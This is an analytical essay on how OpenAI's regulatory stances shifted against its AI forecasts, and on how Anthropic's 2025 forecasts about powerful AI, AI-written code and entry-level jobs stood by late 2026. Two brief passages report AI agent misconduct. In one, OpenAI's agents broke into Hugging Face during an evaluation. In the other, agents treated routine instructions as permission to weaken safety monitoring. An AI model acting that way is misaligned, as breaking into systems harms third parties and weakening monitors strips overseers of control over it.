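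Kwon said very little about the bill's requirements. He preferred federal law, and OpenAI had endorsed a Senate bill to give the government's new AI Safety Institute a firm legal basis. But Congress was not close to imposing duties like those in SB 1047, so in practice the choice was between a state law and no law. Anthropic had asked for amendments, got many of them, and told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

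Altman testified in the Senate again in May 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Press reports of the hearing quoted him as saying that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI. Two years earlier, he had proposed an agency that could refuse a company permission to build a model.

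### Tests without a veto

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for a federal law. In it, the company reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement. The term means AI systems designing and training more capable successors, but OpenAI used it loosely for any AI that speeds up AI development. The company said recursive self-improvement could be the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade.

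OpenAI asked Congress to require companies to submit their most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, for evaluation before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. OpenAI also wanted yearly outside audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and it wanted the federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

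The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that such a requirement is effective only if CAISI has enough staff and equipment to keep up with every release. The blogger thezvi was more favourable in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, saying the plan far exceeded expectations.

The next day Altman was in Washington to argue against mandatory approval of AI models. Rozen (2026), in CNA's *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*, noted that OpenAI was preparing to file for a stock market listing and that federal requirements could hurt its profits if they slowed new models. Rozen also reported that Anthropic had filed two days earlier.

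President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that asked labs to give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models. Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right". Three weeks later, officials were approving OpenAI's early customers for GPT-5.6 Sol one at a time, with a limit of about 20, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist*. OpenAI objected that this should not become "the long-term default". Fortune (2026) reported that by the model's public release in July, Altman was saying that the company had made many changes during its talks with officials, and that government testing was good if the process met certain conditions.

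In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Altman called the break-in "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally" and said OpenAI had stopped training the model, according to Semafor. On 29 July he said he supported legislation to slow AI development (Semafor, *Altman says he supports AI regulation*, 2026).

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the new position on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), which called for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Three days later Altman backed Dario Amodei's proposal for a slowdown. In posts on 14 September, which ETV Bharat reprinted in *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026), Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption.

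Even then, OpenAI did not return to its 2023 proposal for licensing. Lehane offered the June plan as the template for a federal law, and under that plan the company still decides whether to release an AI model.

### Whether the requests follow from the forecasts

The table pairs each position with an AI forecast that OpenAI or Altman made at about the same time. The first three come from OpenAI's post *Governance of superintelligence* and Altman's essays *The Intelligence Age* and *Reflections*.

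| Date | Forecast or assessment | Request | Funding at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI might outdo experts in most fields within ten years | License the most capable models | Microsoft had agreed in January to invest about $10 billion |
| August and September 2024 | Superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away | Reject SB 1047 and leave frontier safety to the federal government | Raising $6.6 billion |
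| January and May 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | Do not require approval before release | $40 billion round announced in March |
| June 2026 | Early signs of recursive self-improvement | Require tests, but with no power to block | Preparing a listing |
| September 2026 | AI already speeds up AI research, but full recursive self-improvement has not begun | Require national safety rules and agree on when to slow or stop | Listing postponed |

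The forecasts stayed high throughout, so they were not the reason the requests changed. A legislator who believed them all would still not know whether to license the labs or leave them alone. That depends on other questions, such as whether an accident is a worse danger than China taking the lead, and whether officials can judge a model quickly and well. Altman stressed accidents in 2023 and the race with other countries in 2025. Either emphasis could be right, but he needed to explain why the balance between the two dangers had shifted.

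OpenAI argued in 2026 against giving CAISI a veto because a new agency with too few experts might hold up models that defenders need against hackers, and because a single gatekeeper might make mistakes that several evaluators would catch. These worries are reasonable, but they apply mostly to an agency that is not ready. OpenAI proposed delaying mandatory testing until CAISI had the capacity for it, and could have proposed the same for the veto, but instead ruled it out. OpenAI's forecast that AI may soon be improving itself also counts against its request, because a mistaken release would then do more harm, which strengthens the case for a veto.

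### Commercial interest, politics or learning

Commercial interest could explain equally well why OpenAI asked for licences, which keep out rivals, and why it later opposed them to save money. This explanation is worth testing only if its proponents say when OpenAI's interest changed.

One such version is that OpenAI had the best model in May 2023 and would have gained from a barrier to competitors, while by 2025 it had strong competitors and needed to release models quickly. This fits the first four rows of the table fairly well. It also fits OpenAI's pattern of opposing written legislation. The company resisted both the AI Act and SB 1047, which would have applied to its own products, whereas the licence was an idea with no bill behind it. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* adds that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for serious harm unless they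 had acted recklessly or intentionally, but in the June 2026 plan the company rejected "blanket safe harbors".

Commercial interest explains OpenAI's position in September 2026 less well, because the company also gave up things of value. It stopped training a model and postponed its listing. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* quoted Altman telling *Fortune* that it was "an ill-advised moment to go public". These sacrifices are evidence that OpenAI was sincere, although the break-in had probably made the listing less attractive anyway. A slowdown might still help a company that has fallen behind, and ThePrint reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion when OpenAI's was about $40 billion. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) noted that some regulation could also favour the leading labs over smaller ones.

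In September, Lehane announced OpenAI's support for four California bills that the legislature had already passed. These endorsements are a useful check on OpenAI's positions because they concerned actual legislation. One bill would set standards for AI auditors, one would create a way to designate independent safety assessors, and one would make companies that synthesize genes screen for dangerous orders. None of these three would directly cost OpenAI much. The fourth would require age checks, risk assessments and audits for chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers, and could apply to ChatGPT.

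A changed political climate explains the tone of Altman's testimony better than its content. In May 2023 the Biden administration was working on AI safety, and senators of both parties wanted to hear about risk. By May 2025 President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and the Senate called its hearing "Winning the AI Race", so a witness who wanted to be heard would have talked about winning. However, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while Biden was president, so its move away from strict rules began before the political change. In June 2026 OpenAI opposed mandatory approval just as the Trump administration was moving towards closer vetting. Politics may also have lowered Altman's expectations. He told Axios in September 2026 that after his first testimony he had thought Congress would act, but that it seems "very hard to get Congress to do big things".

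If OpenAI was sincerely learning which rules work, it should have changed its positions after events that taught it something, and it should say what it got wrong. Its change in the summer of 2026 seems to fit this pattern. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so a rule that applied only to finished products would not have stopped them. Altman drew that lesson, writing that the labs' older safety policies had focused on releasing finished models and neglected what happens during development. Constantin reports in *Sam Altman* (2026) that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that a step is safe, before training runs it expects to increase capabilities significantly. Lehane also admitted that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the California bills and was "reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities".

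OpenAI's change of position between 2023 and 2025 does not seem to have come from experience. The United States had not tried a licensing system and seen it fail, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect. The experience with GPT-5.6 can't explain the change either, because Altman was already opposing approval a year earlier.

OpenAI has also not been fully candid about its record. Lehane wrote in September 2026 that the company "has supported" SB 53, the law California passed in 2025 after the veto of SB 1047. But OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and in August 2025, while the legislature was considering it, Lehane asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed a federal or European agreement. According to Platformer, OpenAI also had a sheriff's deputy deliver a subpoena to the home of a campaigner for SB 53, as part of an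 inquiry into whether Elon Musk was directing or influencing non-profits that opposed OpenAI.

Commercial interest therefore seems to best explain why OpenAI resisted binding rules up to June 2026, while politics seems to have affected how it argued against them. Learning is a good explanation for the change in its position after the break-in. However, OpenAI still hasn't supported a law that would let someone else stop a release, which is the part of that change that would hurt its business most.

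### Did developers leave California?

Kwon's warning about engineers leaving was a forecast of a law's effects, but he gave no date or number. Two weeks earlier, Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, had been more careful in a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. Kwon quoted her as seeing a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California, but in his own words he said the bill "would" cause this.

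Wiener replied that the argument made no sense, because SB 1047 would have applied to any company doing business in California. To escape the bill, OpenAI would have had to give up its Californian customers, not just move its head office to Texas. Start-ups developing less powerful models had even less reason to move, since the bill's duties did not cover them, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener explained in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*.

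The veto left that prediction untested, but SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Both bills set a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training for the models they cover.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Before release | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model |
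| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down completely | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year | No such duty |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The labs' finances show no sign that SB 53 has driven investors away. OpenAI and Anthropic, both headquartered in San Francisco, have together attracted more than $300 billion in investment and commitments since the law took effect, excluding sums that appear in two announcements. However, much of that money will pay for chips and data centres in other states, so it is better evidence of investors' confidence in the companies than of where engineers live.

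One lab, Palo Alto-based xAI, did come under an out-of-state owner when SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas, took it over. But Musk announced SpaceX's move to Texas in 2024 in protest at a California law about gender identity in schools, and he publicly supported SB 1047.

Lofgren also worried that companies would hold back models. Federal action did delay or interrupt the release of some models in 2026, though not because of SB 53. The administration pressed OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and export controls forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time, as Fortune reported in July.

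OpenAI's own conduct is better evidence against the prediction. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) praised California for establishing "the core disclosure framework" and urged other states to align with it. OpenAI's June plan for a federal law included yearly audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection and security for unreleased models, all of which were in SB 1047. Kwon had objected that these matters belonged to the federal government, so including them in a federal plan is consistent with that objection. But OpenAI now also supports an Illinois law with yearly audits, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected state safety laws to drive its engineers away.

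SB 53 is only a partial test of whether SB 1047 would have driven companies out of California, because it left out the provisions that AI labs had most reason to fear. For a model whose computing cost $1 billion, the fine for a first violation of SB 1047 could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. SB 1047 would also have let courts judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish certain information and follow their own safety frameworks.

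The period is also short, and the boom in AI investment could hide a modest loss. OpenAI's fundraising would not reflect a founder's decision in 2026 to start a company in Austin instead of California. A proper test of Kwon's claim would compare the numbers of AI engineers, new companies and office leases in California before and after January 2026 with those in states that have no such law. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, so they cannot be used for comparison. Illinois will provide a somewhat harder test in 2028, when its audits begin.

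## Anthropic's 2025 forecasts, checked at the end of 2026

OpenAI's forecasts of superintelligence were mostly too distant or too vague to check yet, but Anthropic gave nearer dates. Between March and May 2025, the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast when "powerful AI" would arrive, how much code AI would soon be writing, and how many junior office workers might lose their jobs to it. The code forecast and much of the powerful AI forecast can now be judged. The jobs forecast runs until 2030, so the figures so far can show only whether the economy is heading that way.

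### What Anthropic told the White House

Early in 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March with ten pages of recommendations, which rested on a forecast of "powerful AI". It defined this as AI with four properties:

- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
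- It can use every interface open to a person doing digital work, including a mouse, a keyboard and the internet.
- It can work through complex tasks alone for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification as a capable employee would.
- It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic and Amodei gave the date in several ways that month, and some of them are much firmer than others.

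| Where | Wording | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Submission, definition of powerful AI | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Never, strictly, because "could" and "as soon as" allow any later date |
| Submission, introduction | "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 |
| Summary on Anthropic's website | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Spring 2027 |
| Amodei's talk on 10 March | Two, three or "maybe four years", with "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confidence | March 2029, though he allowed a 20–30% chance of being wrong |

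The Anthropic web summary attributes its date to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the essay says only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The summary's firm wording also overstates what he believed. If he was 70–80% confident of a date up to four years away, his confidence in a date two years away can't have been higher and was probably much lower. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported that Amodei expected such systems to "reach consumers" as early as 2026, though Anthropic had not mentioned consumers.

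Anthropic announced on 3 March, three days before the submission, that it had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic raises $3.5B at $61.5B valuation to advance its AI research*, 2025). The document therefore came too late to help sell those shares, but investors could have heard the belief behind it from Amodei long before they invested. In the talk on 10 March, he said that around 2019, when training a model cost as little as $1,000, he and his future co-founders had noticed that AI improved steadily with more computing and data.

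The forecast supported six groups of requests, but some of them needed it much more than others.

| Request | Who would gain | How much it depends on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing of models for national security risks | The public, and any lab that wants its rivals tested | Moderately, since building the capacity takes time |
| Tighter export controls on AI chips | American labs competing with Chinese ones, at the expense of chip sellers | Moderately, since a lead matters most just before a breakthrough |
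| Government help in protecting labs from spies | The labs | Slightly |
| 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | The labs and data centre builders | Heavily |
| AI for all federal work with text, images, audio or video | Companies that sell AI, including Anthropic | Hardly at all, since the models of 2025 could already help |
| Better official statistics on AI and work | The public | Hardly at all |

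The fifty gigawatts Anthropic asked for was about as much as the whole American grid had added in 2024. Anthropic based the figure on a projection that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. If powerful AI were ten years away, the country could build the power stations more slowly, so predicting too early a date would have helped Anthropic more with this request than with its others.

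When Amodei described the plan on 10 March, he talked about speeding up drug approvals, a proposal that was not in the submission, and left out the request for the government to use more AI.

The government published its Action Plan in July 2025. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's measures on infrastructure, federal use of AI and safety testing, and noted that many of them reflected Anthropic's submission. This overlap is weak evidence of influence, because other AI companies had also asked for power and faster permits. Anthropic still wanted strict export controls, which Amodei had called the most important policy for American national security. The administration had just decided to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip that Anthropic had specifically asked it to control.

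### How much of "powerful AI" exists

Mathematics and computer science have no Nobel Prize, so a reasonable substitute for the comparison with prize winners is whether AI can solve problems that the best people in a field have tried and failed to solve. AI met this test in late 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November, also produced with AI. Anthropic's forecast was about AI in general, so OpenAI's results count in Anthropic's favour.

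The evidence in biology is thinner. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that a diagnostic system got 83% of very hard medical cases right, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference works. But recognising a known disease is a different skill from discovering how a disease works. Laboratory experiments also take months or years, so an AI system could be capable of such discoveries well before anyone could see the results.

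AI is noticeably weak at judging which research is worth doing, something Nobel Prize winners tend to be good at. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026) had models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers estimated 77% for humans.

Some of what Anthropic forecast about interfaces already existed when it made the forecast. In October 2024 the company had released a version of Claude that could move a mouse and type, though not reliably. By March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 75% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of ordinary computer tasks on which people score about 72%.

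Amodei had spoken on 10 March of AI that could do any remote work, which would mean doing whole jobs rather than single tasks on a computer. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that Claude did not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes his findings, which come from records of how people use Claude and so may understate what Claude could do if employers let it.

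AI can now work alone on some large software projects for days. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Translation suits AI unusually well because a computer can compare the new program with the old one. Models are worse at asking when they are unsure, which is the last part of Anthropic's description. According to ABC News, in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, instead of asking first as a capable employee would have.

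The property about physical equipment is easy to meet, because it requires only that AI can control machines through a digital connection. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory to run, and had cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. That meets the wording for laboratory equipment, but it is little evidence that AI can control equipment in factories.

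Powerful AI has not arrived if the description is read strictly, as requiring one system to have all four properties in most disciplines. A more lenient reading could rest on mathematics, where AI has gone beyond the description, and on much of software, where AI meets it. The web summary's deadline is still a few months away, and the date in the submission allows for all of 2027 as well.

### Ninety per cent of whose code?

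At a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, on 10 March 2025, its president, Michael Froman, asked Amodei what AI would do to jobs. According to the council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei replied that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months". He added that in twelve months AI might be "writing essentially all of the code". The deadline for 90% was therefore 10 September 2025 at the latest, and the deadline for nearly all code was March 2026.

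Amodei went on to say that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how to design it and whether it was secure, and that they would be more productive as long as AI was bad at those things. He expected AI to eventually take over those tasks too. Headlines generally left out these remarks.

Anthropic had closed its funding round a week earlier, so it had little need to impress investors that evening. But it had recently released Claude Code, a tool that writes software, and a forecast that AI would soon write nearly all code was good publicity for the tool. Amodei didn't tie the forecast to a particular law, but he asked for export controls, model testing, help against spies and more electricity in the same talk.

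He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, which is the plainest reading, he was badly wrong. DX, a company that sells software for measuring programmers' work, found that AI wrote about 22% of the code that more than 135,000 developers added to their companies' products between July and October 2025. Google's managers put the share of its new code written by AI at about half in late 2025, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it at 75% in April 2026. The companies count in different ways, but that cannot explain the gap between DX's 22% and the 90% he forecast.

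Amodei reads his forecast more narrowly. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview with Patel, he said the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. He remembered making it eight or nine months earlier, though it was closer to eleven.

Anthropic's own figures don't fit this very well. Claude's share of all the code the company kept passed 80% in May 2026 and 90% in September 2026, a year after the forecast's deadline. Infobae reported the September figure from Anthropic's October securities filing. Amodei may have been counting something else, such as the work of particular teams or all the code that engineers generated, including scripts they used once and threw away.

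### Why the share of code is not productivity

Patel told Amodei that compilers, which turn a programmer's text into instructions for a machine, already "write" all software in a sense. Amodei agreed that the share of lines was a very weak measure. He described a series of stages in which AI first writes 90% of the code, then all of it, then does 90% of an engineer's other tasks, such as testing and writing documents, and then all of today's tasks. Even then, engineers might manage the AI or take on new work. He does expect demand for engineers to fall by 90%, but later still. People who took "90% of the code" to mean "90% of the programmers" had confused the first stage with the last.

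Some arithmetic shows why the early stages can have modest effects. If writing code takes a share s of an engineer's time and AI does it k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose writing code takes 30% of an engineer's time on a job. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the engineer would finish in 70% of the original time and be about 1.4 times as productive. But if checking and fixing the AI's code took 40% of the original time, the job would take 10% longer than before, even though AI wrote all the code.

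In the first half of 2025, when Amodei was making his forecast, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, ran a randomised trial of how AI affects programmers' speed. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it. Beforehand they had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

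That result is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Those who had been in the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers kept tasks they did not want to do without AI out of the experiment. Both trials also predate the models of late 2026, which can do far more.

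The two trials are better evidence of how well programmers judge their own speed than of what AI can do today. Anthropic's filing also reported that the amount of code each engineer contributed per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Much of the extra code may be useful, but when code takes almost no effort to write, people also write tests, experiments and small tools that they would once have skipped. Outsiders would learn more about productivity from how quickly the company finishes projects of a fixed size.

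### The warning about entry-level jobs

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025) reported Amodei's warning that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. This wording is the reporters' summary of an interview. In the closest direct quotation, Amodei imagined a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". Taken literally, that is a different measure from unemployment, which counts only people looking for work. About 40% of American adults have no job now, most of them because they are retired, studying or caring for someone.

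Amodei repeated the figure for entry-level jobs in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The interview contains no calculation for either number. The forecast uses the word "could" and a range of one to five years, so it cannot clearly fail before May 2030.

Anthropic was not selling shares at the time, as far as outsiders know. Twelve days before the interview appeared, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $2.5B in debt to finance growth investments* (2025) reported that banks had agreed to lend Anthropic up to $2.5 billion. In mid-July the company was still "not formally fundraising", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Draws Investor Interest at Over $100 Billion Valuation* (2025), although investors were approaching it with offers. Its next round closed in September and raised $13 billion.

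A more natural suspicion is that Amodei wanted to sell Anthropic's product. He gave the interview after a day on stage promoting Claude 4, and an employer who hears that AI can replace half of the junior staff may well want to buy it. He told Axios that critics accuse him of hype, and said they should ask themselves, "what if they're right?"

His requests were milder than his warning. He wanted companies and officials to tell workers what was coming, and suggested a "token tax" under which AI companies would give perhaps 3% of their revenue to the government to redistribute. Axios also collected ideas from Anthropic and others, such as retraining workers and holding more briefings for Congress.

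Amodei pointed out that the tax was against his own economic interest. That is true, but he risked little by saying so, because Congress was not about to pass one. At Anthropic's October 2026 run rate of $81 billion, the company would pay about $2.4 billion a year. Each trillion dollars raised would require $33 trillion of AI sales, more than the United States produces in a year, though Axios thought the tax could eventually raise trillions.

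His message has also moved back and forth. Lichtenberg's *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026) reported that he changed it in May 2026, while presenting Anthropic's products to the financial industry in New York. He argued there that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and get ten times as much done. In June he again warned of lasting job losses and suggested wage insurance and a universal basic income. In September, Anthropic published three scenarios for the US job market. Jassem's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) summed them up as a loss of up to a fifth of white-collar jobs in four years. That loss would match the 2025 warning only if entry-level posts made up two-fifths of white-collar jobs and AI eliminated none of the others.

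Amodei was at his calmest about jobs in early May 2026, weeks before Anthropic announced a $65 billion funding round, and sounded the alarm again in June, after the company had filed for its listing. If he were using fear about jobs to sell shares, he should have been most alarming just before a sale. This pattern fits an executive who adjusts his tone to customers better than one who exaggerates for investors, though it also fits someone who is unsure what will happen to jobs.

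### What the job figures show so far

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). For the rate to reach even 10%, about ten million more people would have to be out of work and looking for a job.

The low unemployment rate makes the job market look a little better than it is. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports that the labour force had shrunk by about a million people in a year, and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. But even if all of those million had lost their jobs and were still looking, the rate would be only about 4.6%. Retirement and tighter immigration probably explain much of the fall in the labour force.

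U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). AI doesn't appear to have caused the losses, which were largest in hotels, restaurants, warehouses and government. The professional and business services sector, which employs many office workers, gained 17,000 jobs.

Total employment can also hide AI's effects, because the AI boom creates jobs as well. If an accountant loses a job and an electrician gains one, the total stays the same. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) links part of the growth in construction and manufacturing to the boom. Those sectors had added 95,000 and 101,000 jobs, respectively, by October.

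#### The missing office jobs

Figures for office work alone look more like what Amodei described. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The study found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that, for the most part, companies had stopped hiring people rather than fired them.

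The number of missing jobs is the difference between actual employment and a projection, so it depends on which trend the researcher extends. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Levanon, used growth from 2015 to 2019 for a similar group of industries and found a gap twice as large. The fall of 700,000 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on any trend.

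The study is not fully independent of the AI companies either. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation among the anchor partners of RAISE US. RAISE US also has some reason to find disruption, because it exists to help workers through it. But its chief executive, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, expects AI to eventually create more jobs than it destroys.

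The timing makes it hard to blame AI for the whole gap. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) dates the employment peak in core office industries to November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, when hardly any employer could yet have replaced staff with it. Interest rates had been rising since that spring, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Burning Glass researchers accept that both may have contributed. But output in these industries kept growing while employment fell by 1.9%. A simple slump would have reduced both, so workers in these industries have become more productive, and AI is a likely reason for the later years.

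#### Young workers

No official statistic counts entry-level office jobs, so economists usually look at young workers in occupations "exposed" to AI, meaning those where AI can do many of the tasks. A report by the World Economic Forum and PwC found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen 16% since late 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-Level Jobs*. Semafor's *Debatable* cites a Stanford analysis that found early-career jobs in exposed fields fell 4.8% in a year.

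At 4.8% a year, these jobs would shrink by about 22% between May 2025 and May 2030. To halve them in those five years, the decline would have had to average about 13% a year. After a year and a half at 4.8%, it would have to average about 16% a year from now until May 2030. For Amodei's forecast to come true, the losses must therefore accelerate sharply. He says they will, because he expects employers to switch to AI suddenly once it is good enough.

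Other researchers doubt that AI is the main cause of even the present decline. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes it to low hiring in every industry, including those that make little use of AI. Workers are also staying where they are, so newcomers struggle to find jobs. All4Ed (2026) cites research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland by Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak, who found that college graduates had been losing their advantage in finding jobs for decades before the pandemic or AI.

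These explanations do not account for one Burning Glass finding. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3–8% below its average since 2021, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. A general hiring freeze should have affected the share in both.

Data on individual companies point the other way. Ramp, which sells expense software, found that companies grew their workforces by 10.2% in the two years after adopting AI, and their entry-level staff by more. Growing companies may be quicker to buy new tools. They may also have taken business from competitors that then cut jobs, which a study of adopters would miss.

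Some of the evidence against Amodei's timetable comes from inside Anthropic. In the July essay, McCrory found that unemployment had not risen more among people whose work Claude is often used to automate than among other workers. He saw weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs, and acknowledged that recursive self-improvement could change everything. But he did not expect AI to have noticeably raised unemployment by July 2027. Outsiders can check that forecast almost three years before Amodei's ends.

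McCrory works for Anthropic, which was then preparing to list its shares. The company could benefit commercially from a calm forecast, which could reassure politicians, or from an alarming one, which could impress employers. Its interests therefore don't help in deciding which to believe.

### Critics, defenders and the score

Critics can fairly say that Anthropic made strong claims and then defended weaker versions of them. Its website said that powerful AI "will emerge" in late 2026 or early 2027, while its submission said only that it "could" arrive that soon. Anthropic later defended a forecast about "the code" as a forecast about the code at some places. A forecaster who can choose the interpretation afterwards will rarely be wrong, and by then the strong version has already reached investors and officials.

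Defenders can reply that Amodei was open about his doubts. He gave odds, and told the audience on 10 March that he might be "high on my own supply". He was also right about the direction when many people thought his forecasts absurd, and a government that had ignored him because he ran an AI company would have been less prepared for 2026. They can also point out that he said he wanted his jobs warning to make governments act. If governments act and the jobs survive as a result, his forecast will look wrong because the warning worked.

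Anthropic's 2025 forecasts were most accurate about what AI would be able to do and less accurate about how quickly other companies would use it. So far, there is little sign of the unemployment the company warned of. This pattern fits the advantage lab staff have in judging what the next models will do. Legislators could reasonably give more weight to the company's forecasts of capability than to its forecasts of economic effects.

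Forecasts of AI capability can also affect whether they come true. Asked what could stop progress, Amodei named a war that cut off the supply of chips, a flaw in the newest training methods, and a fall in the stock market. If investors stopped believing in AI, he said, the labs could not pay for the computing that would prove those investors wrong. Conversely, a forecast that persuades investors helps fund the work that makes it come true, so its success is slightly weaker evidence of foresight than it looks.

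| Claim | Date made | Measure | Result by early December 2026 | Remaining dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | 6 March 2025 | The four properties in the submission | Exceeded in mathematics, met in much of software, unproven in biology and most other office work | Whether one system must have every property, and which of the dates to use |
| AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | 10 March 2025 | Share of new code by September 2025 | Wrong for the industry (about 22%); Anthropic reached 90% a year late | Whether he meant everyone's code, and whether some teams got there in time |
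| AI may write essentially all code in twelve months | 10 March 2025 | Share of new code by March 2026 | Did not happen, even at Anthropic | How much "may" excuses |
| Half of entry-level office jobs could go in one to five years | 28 May 2025 | Young workers in exposed jobs | Not due until May 2030; down 16% since late 2022 | How much of the fall AI caused |
| Unemployment could reach 10–20% in one to five years | 28 May 2025 | Official US rate | Not due until May 2030; 4.0% in November 2026 | Whether losses will come suddenly |

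### Forecasts by Musk and Hassabis

Elon Musk's forecasts have been bolder and less accurate than Amodei's. In April 2024, while his company xAI was raising $6 billion, he said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025, or within two years. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he pushed the date back by a year or more, saying he expected such AI by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest.

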